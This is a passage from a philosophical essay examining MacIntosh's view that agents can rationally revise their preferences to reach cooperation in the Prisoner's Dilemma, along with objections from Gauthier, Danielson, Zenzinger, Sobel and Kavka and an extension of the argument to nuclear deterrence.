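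This works only if rank 3 takes priority over rank 5, so that Ann values having cooperated with a like-minded person even if that person defects. If she cooperates and Bob unexpectedly defects, the outcome fits both rank 3, because she cooperated with a like-minded person, and rank 5, because she cooperated alone. The two ranks therefore overlap, although MacIntosh says that the ranks describe different conditions and so do not conflict. If rank 5 took priority, cooperating would expose Ann to her worst outcome, and she would again need to know what Bob was going to do.

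Suppose Ann meets Carol, who cooperates with everyone. Carol fits clause (ii), so Ann's strongest preference is to defect against her. By their original preferences, Ann gets 4 and Carol gets 1.

The clause about people like Carol also affects whom Ann counts as like-minded. Someone who cooperates with Carol is not choosing as if his first preference were rank 1, so he does not qualify under rank 3. As Gauthier worded his definition, constrained maximizers cooperate with Carol, so rank 3, taken literally, gives Ann no reason to cooperate with them. She might still cooperate with one to get rank 2, but only if she expected him to cooperate too, which is the problem with the Assurance Game again.

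### Is the solution circular?

Campbell had pointed out a circularity problem in solutions of this kind. Suppose Ann and Bob each prefer to cooperate if the other prefers to cooperate. Neither has an unconditional preference to cooperate, so nothing triggers cooperation. MacIntosh avoids this by making rank 3 depend only on the other person's first two preferences. Ranks 1 and 2 do not refer to rank 3, so Ann can tell whether Bob qualifies without circularity.

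MacIntosh also says that Ann does not have to wait for Bob to change his preferences before she changes hers. The payoffs by her original preferences bear him out for the three main types of partner:

| Ann's partner | Ann keeps her old preferences | Ann adopts the five ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Straightforward maximizer | 2 | 2 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 4 | 4 |
| Someone with the five ranks | 2 | 3 |

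MacIntosh also claims that Ann does not need to know what Bob will do before she acts. He says she cooperates because of Bob's preferences, not because Bob is going to cooperate. Clause (i) makes this doubtful, since it requires her to defect against anyone who will likely defect.

MacIntosh does not work through the case that tests this claim, so the following example extends his argument. Suppose Ann and Bob both hold the five-rank ordering, but each expects the other to defect. Each then fits clause (i), so each most prefers to defect against the other, and both do. Both expectations are correct, and both players satisfy their strongest preference. But by their original preferences they get 2 each, the outcome they were trying to escape.

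MacIntosh explains in a note that he included clause (i) to protect Ann against accidents. She might discover, after choosing her preferences, that Bob is not perfectly rational or that something has prevented him from acting on his preferences. But Bob might also defect because he expects Ann to, and he would then be acting on his preferences and making no mistake. MacIntosh could reply that rational players who know each other's preferences have no reason to expect defection, but their rationality does not rule out each expecting the other to defect, just as it does not in the Assurance Game.

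The five-rank ordering helps when Ann has no expectation either way. She then has no grounds for applying clause (i), so she cooperates, whereas Assurance Game preferences would leave her choice undetermined. But this improvement is smaller than it seems. If "likely" means "more likely than not", Ann defects against a like-minded Bob when *p* is below one half and cooperates otherwise. With MacIntosh's utilities, an agent with Assurance Game preferences does the same, except that she is indifferent when *p* is exactly one half.

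MacIntosh could fix this by narrowing clause (i) so that it covers people who will defect by mistake or because something interferes with them, but not people who will defect only because they expect Ann to. Ann would then have no reason to defect against a like-minded Bob just because he was nervous about her. Bob could work this out, so he would have no reason to be nervous. The drawback is that if Bob were nervous anyway, Ann would cooperate with him and get 1.

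### Why not choose preferences that are easy to satisfy?

If Ann can choose what to want, she might seem to have a much simpler way out. She could come to want only to have cooperated, and then cooperating would give her everything she wanted, whatever Bob did. She could just as well come to want only to have defected, so rationality might not seem to favour any particular solution. MacIntosh credits this worry to Danielson and several others, and says it was a problem for an earlier version of his proposal.

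He answers that the objection misunderstands utility. A utility number measures how strongly Ann prefers an outcome, not an amount of happiness she is trying to build up by any available means. When she chooses new preferences, she still wants less time in jail, so she has a reason to make only the changes that will help her get it. If she came to love cooperating with everyone for its own sake, other people would exploit her and she would get 1. If she came to love defecting, she would get 2 against anyone who could see that she had. Her delight afterwards would not count in favour of either change, because she does not now want to be delighted by such things.

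In his 1992 paper, MacIntosh adds that a change of preferences should be "the minimum mutilation required". Ann's old preferences generally lead her to do what serves them, so she should keep as much of that tendency as she can. In Kavka's toxin puzzle, for example, she should go on avoiding nausea except when, as here, she had to commit herself to bringing it on to get the million dollars. She should not come to love nausea itself. Likewise, in the Prisoner's Dilemma, she should go on minimizing her jail time except when she meets someone like-minded, so she stays willing to exploit Carol.

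This reply deals with preferences that are easy to satisfy, but Danielson had a related worry that is harder to dismiss. If people can choose their preferences strategically, each might make herself want something more so that she can demand more for giving it up. MacIntosh answers that this does not happen in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where both players gain by coordinating their preferences and neither gains by outdoing the other. He is right about the game in the table, which has only one sensible agreement. But suppose Ann and Bob had to agree on how to divide a sum of money or get nothing. Ann might then do best, by her original preferences, to become someone who would rather get nothing than accept less than nine tenths, and Bob would have the same reason to do so.

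## Can agents change their preferences in this way, and would the result be morality?

Danielson asked why acting on a preference should be freer than acting on a mechanism. MacIntosh answered that a free agent does what she wants on balance. Danielson then asked why, if Ann should drop a constraining disposition once it has got Bob to cooperate, she should not drop a cooperative preference too.

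### Preferences, rules and mechanisms

In *Preference's Progress*, MacIntosh replies by extending this balance test to all attitudes. A constraining disposition fails the test because it reflects only the balance of Ann's earlier preferences.

To show that his solution does not require agents to have preferences, MacIntosh applies it to imaginary beings that only follow rules, such as perfect Kantians or machines running a program. Their rules must still have an order of priority, or nothing would distinguish appropriate behaviour from whatever they happened to do. Suppose the top rule is to spend as little time in jail as possible. Two beings with this rule both defect and get 2 each. Each would comply better with the rule by replacing it with a rule to cooperate with any being that has a suitably cooperative rule, and otherwise to minimize jail time.

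A being might have both preferences and rules that are independent of them. If it ranks the two together, the rules work just as preferences do. If it has no single ranking, there is no answer to what it should do. MacIntosh concludes that every conclusive reason for action has the form of maximizing on some consistent ordering.

This answers Danielson, but it also brings MacIntosh's position closer to those of his opponents. If any ranked rule can count as something an agent maximizes on, then Mintoff's resolute agent, who ranks her commitment above the extra unit, is a maximizer too. MacIntosh even calls it "an acceptable variant on my solution" for Ann to acquire an overriding preference for acting on a principle like Gauthier's. They still disagree about whether Ann can want 4 more than 3 while she has good reason to settle for 3. Gauthier thinks she can, and observing her behavior would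 not settle the question because she cooperates either way.

The balance test also does not depend on where preferences come from. Under it, a hypnotist who overrode Ann's preferences would make her unfree, but one who replaced them all would not. MacIntosh (2013) accepts this in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*. He says that if a hypnotist or a pill changes someone's desires, what she does because of the new desires is still action, and it is rational if it serves them.

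### Could Ann change back?

Zenzinger thinks MacIntosh's emphasis on freedom creates a problem for MacIntosh's view, because if Ann can change her preferences before Bob chooses, she can change them again afterwards. Zenzinger asks what rule people will follow when they make such changes, and argues that a prudent first mover will fear the worst and defect.

He was responding to MacIntosh's 1988 and 1989 papers. *Preference's Progress* supplies the missing rule in principle (f), which lets Ann change her preferences only in order to better satisfy her present ones.

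The reversion objection depends on Ann still preferring 4 to 3 after Bob has cooperated. But once she has revised her preferences, she would rather cooperate with him than defect, and going back to her old preferences would lead her to defect. MacIntosh describes the revised agent as "a happy and willing Co-operator". She also could not choose a preference that expires once Bob has moved, because Bob would see that it was going to expire.

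An agent with no reason to change back could still do so, however, and Zenzinger wanted a guarantee. He expects MacIntosh to reply that people will estimate how likely an unwelcome change is, but MacIntosh would then have to show that a cautious first mover would rely on the estimate. Suppose Bob thinks there is a probability *r* that Ann will revert and defect. By his original preferences, his expected payoff from cooperating is 3(1 − *r*) + 1*r*, or 3 − 2*r*, which is better than the 2 he gets from joint defection as long as *r* is below one half. Someone who guards only against the worst outcome will refuse to cooperate whenever *r* is above zero, but MacIntosh and Gauthier both assume agents who maximize expected utility. For those agents, Zenzinger's objection shows only that cooperation depends on a fair amount of confidence in the other person's rationality.

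### Is it morality if she wants to do it?

An anonymous referee for *Preference's Progress* objected that if cooperating is maximizing for Ann, it is merely prudent. Gauthier had made this complaint about Hobbes, and Zenzinger thinks it also applies to MacIntosh. He compares the role of justice in MacIntosh's theory with that of the sovereign in Hobbes's, since both change what people prefer to do.

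MacIntosh finds two features of morality in Gauthier's account and claims to preserve both. A moral act carries out a strategy that leaves everyone better off when their interests partly conflict, and a person ought to do it whether or not she *initially* wants to. Ann's cooperation is part of a strategy that gives her and Bob 3 each instead of 2. Changing her preference served the interest she started with, but cooperating goes against it, since defecting would get her less time in jail.

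MacIntosh thinks this also separates Ann from Hobbes's agents, who keep their covenants because they fear a penalty and so have no reason to keep one when they can escape it. Ann has come to care about cooperating for its own sake and would do it even unobserved. MacIntosh adds that even Kant allowed moral acts to serve the agent's interest, as long as that interest was not her motive.

MacIntosh also suggests why philosophers came to think of morality as constraint. Since Hume, they had seen no way for reason to criticize what people want, so they looked for reasons people should hold back from pursuing it. Some came to treat this restraint as the essence of morality. But if reason can require people to want something else, they no longer need to hold back.

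This is a good answer about Ann's motive towards Bob, but it is less convincing about her motives as a whole. MacIntosh says moral preferences differ from selfish ones because only complying with a moral principle, or making others better off, can satisfy them. Ann's desire to cooperate with Bob passes this test, but the top rank of her new ordering also includes exploiting Carol, who cooperates with everyone. Her desire to exploit Carol fails the test, and she acquired it by the same reasoning.

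### Does the usefulness of a preference make it rational?

Jordan Howard Sobel, in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, rejects the idea behind principle (f). He thinks a person's preference is rational if it would eventually become stable if she reflected as fully as possible on what she prefers, leaving aside the consequences of having the preference. His example is a person who is sure that only people who do not want wealth ever gain it. However long she thought about it, she might still want wealth for what it is and what it makes possible. Her desire would then be rational, although it might also be rational for her to get rid of it. Sobel treats these as separate questions, for beliefs as well as desires.

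Someone who believes something because she has been offered money to believe it violates the standard that belief should follow evidence. In his 1992 paper on preference revision, MacIntosh argues that a useful change in basic preferences (preferences for things as ends, not as means) violates no such standard. Philosophers usually recognize three reasons for preferring something: that it is objectively good, that it has a property one already likes, or that it would bring about something one already wants. MacIntosh adds a fourth, which is that *preferring* it would bring about something one already wants.

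Sobel's test directly challenges this argument because it offers a standard that useful preferences might violate, without assuming that anything is objectively good. It also uses one of MacIntosh's own points against him, since he denies that a disposition's usefulness makes it rational to act on it, yet holds that a preference's usefulness makes the preference rational. MacIntosh has a partial defence, because once Ann has the new preference, cooperating is maximizing by the ordinary standard, whether or not the preference itself is rational. But without principle (f), he can no longer say that Ann is irrational if she keeps her old preferences.

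Kavka, who refereed the 1992 paper, raised another difficulty. If a preference can be justified only by serving another, the justifications never end, and it is unclear why satisfying any preference should matter to us. MacIntosh replies that to have a basic preference for something just is for it to matter to you. People may be born with their first preferences and need no reason for them, as long as no other preferences would serve those first ones better.

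### Can reason change what a person wants?

MacIntosh thinks a fully rational person could come to want something simply because wanting it would benefit her, though people do not seem able to do this. When she sees good evidence for something, she comes to believe it, and nobody asks how. He claims that her preferences would change just as directly once she saw that the change was justified. In the 2013 paper, MacIntosh imagines people whose desires change automatically whenever the change makes them more likely to get what they originally wanted. They never act against their desires, and he sees nothing irrational about them. They might even pity the rest of us, because our lives will probably go worse.

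The comparison with evidence works only if reason requires the change in preference, which Sobel denies. If he is right, seeing that a new preference would help her would not give Ann that preference. She would need hypnosis or long habituation to acquire it. MacIntosh allows that such conditioning can be rational, so his solution would still be available to some people, but being rational would not be enough to carry it out.

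MacIntosh also asks how Ann can satisfy a preference by giving it up. In what he calls the Gift Dilemma, someone will give you a thing you badly want only if you come to strongly prefer not having it. You can get the thing, but by then you will not be pleased. MacIntosh answers by separating satisfaction from utility. A preference is satisfied when the thing preferred comes about, while utility, as he uses the word here, also requires that you still want it then. He argues that rational agents aim at satisfaction, as when someone makes a will so that her family will inherit her money, though she will not be there to enjoy their security. If you wanted to enjoy owning the gift as well as to own it, you would have no reason to change your preference.

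This reply is sound, and Ann's case is easier. She still wants less time in jail, other things being equal, so she can be glad that changing her preference got her a shorter sentence.

### The same reasoning applied to nuclear retaliation

*Retaliation Rationalized* concerns a dilemma that Kavka devised. You lead a nuclear power, and your only relevant preference is that as few people as possible on either side are harmed. An enemy will probably attack unless you sincerely intend to retaliate. You cannot bluff, because he can see what you are like. If he attacked anyway, retaliating would only add to the harm, and there would be no later enemy to deter.

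Gauthier at first argued that retaliating would be rational because it was rational to intend it. MacIntosh applies the reversion objection to this argument and again proposes a change of preferences as the repair. He says you should come to prefer minimal harm unless you are attacked, and to prefer retaliating above everything else if you are. Your enemy sees this and is probably deterred. If he attacks anyway, you retaliate because you want to.

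In the 1992 paper, MacIntosh supposes that the retaliatory preference gives you a 99 per cent chance of preventing 100 harms and a 1 per cent chance of ending up with 100 harms. Its expected value is 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 100, or 98, whereas refraining from retaliation would save only 50. The comparison favours the new preference only before an attack. Afterwards, the chance of deterrence has gone and refraining still saves 50 by your old preferences, so retaliation is rational only if you no longer hold them.

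He adds that you should prefer to retaliate only against attackers whom your readiness to retaliate made less likely to attack, because you might discover after the attack that the enemy's missiles were locked in from the start and no threat could have stopped them. The attack itself does not prove that your readiness had no effect, since an unlikely attack can still happen.

Once you have the new preference, you could still have a reason to change again. MacIntosh imagines a paternalist who worries about your character. The paternalist will not let you retaliate, but will retaliate for you if you come to want no further harm. You should then become a pacifist, because that is the best way to bring about the retaliation you want.

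These cases count heavily against any general claim that rationally revised preferences are moral ones. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Ann at first cares only about her sentence and ends up willing to keep a fair agreement. In the deterrence case, someone who hates harm to anyone ends up wanting to kill people when it can do no good. The same principle produces both changes, and their direction depends on what the other party responds to. Anyone who could see Ann's preferences and would reward cruelty could give her a reason to become cruel.

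MacIntosh can reply that he calls the new preferences moral only in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where they help carry out an arrangement that both sides find agreeable. That is consistent, but it means the structure of the game, rather than reason alone, makes the preferences moral. When pressed on whether the retaliatory preference is mad, he says perhaps it is "in some moral sense" and that his concern is instrumental rationality. He also says he could defend it as not monstrous, given how the person came to have it, but leaves that for another paper.

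### What MacIntosh kept and changed in 2013

By 1994 Gauthier had given up his defence of nuclear retaliation. His new test compares keeping a commitment with never having made it. Ann may still keep her assurance to Bob under this test, but a threat to retaliate fails it, because carrying out the threat is worse than never having made it.

MacIntosh rejects this division in the 2013 paper. He keeps the reversion objection and applies it to the new test: once Bob has cooperated, Ann would do better by forming and carrying out a new intention to defect. He also keeps his remedy and still holds that it makes both assurances and threats rational. To show how close assurances and threats can be, he describes a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the other player will be 80 per cent likely to cooperate first if you make it certain that you will cooperate second, whatever he does. With the payoffs used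 for Ann and Bob, Ann can expect 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1, or 2.6, if she makes the commitment and 2 if she doesn't. But there is a one in five chance that Bob defects, and she must then cooperate knowing that she will get only 1. The commitment therefore fails Gauthier's new test, although it is rational on MacIntosh's theory.

The example also shows that the preferences have to change. In the five-rank ordering of 1991, Ann most wants to defect against anyone she knows has defected, so she could not give this player the certainty he requires. In 2013 MacIntosh speaks more loosely of coming to care more about keeping certain commitments than about one's original goals. Ann would go back on such a commitment if she learned that it could never have influenced the other player, but not just because she had been unlucky.

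The larger change is that he tries to prove more. The earlier papers mostly assume that rationality serves whatever a person wants. The 2013 paper argues that there is no aim that a rational person must always have, not even that of bringing about what is objectively good. Suppose that you must always act to advance some aim and must never intend to act against it. Suppose also that the only way to advance it is to do something that will give you a conditional intention to act against it. MacIntosh concludes that you both should and should not do that thing, so a theory that imposes both duties contradicts itself. Letting the aim change avoids the contradiction.

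The argument moves too quickly from a ban on having an intention to a ban on doing anything that would produce it. A defender of permanent aims could say that it is rational to cause yourself to have the intention even though the intention itself is irrational. In the same paper, MacIntosh allows something very similar about mechanisms: it can be rational to arm a device that will force your finger onto the button, even if freely pressing it would be irrational. He needs a further reason why you cannot rationally cause yourself to have an irrational intention.

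He also returns to whether the person who retaliates is a monster. He argues that people will blame her for failing to prevent the attack if she keeps her humane aims, and for carrying out her threat if she changes them and has to retaliate. She could escape blame only by both changing and keeping her aims, which is impossible, so he thinks moral obligation must be relative to a person's situation.

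MacIntosh compares an agent facing a nuclear enemy to a child. Children begin as "tiny, selfish gorillas". Their parents can see what they want and will not trust them with treats until they care about fairness for its own sake, so their selfish aims give them a reason to acquire better ones. The agent has the same kind of reason to give up her better aims, and "so we can rationally move to being immoral in certain desperate circumstances". This is hard to reconcile with his claim that it would be unfair to call her immoral. In *Preference's Progress*, the revised agent did the right thing because it was right, but in the 2013 paper, the goodness of an outcome gives her a reason to bring it about only as long as her aims make her responsive to it.
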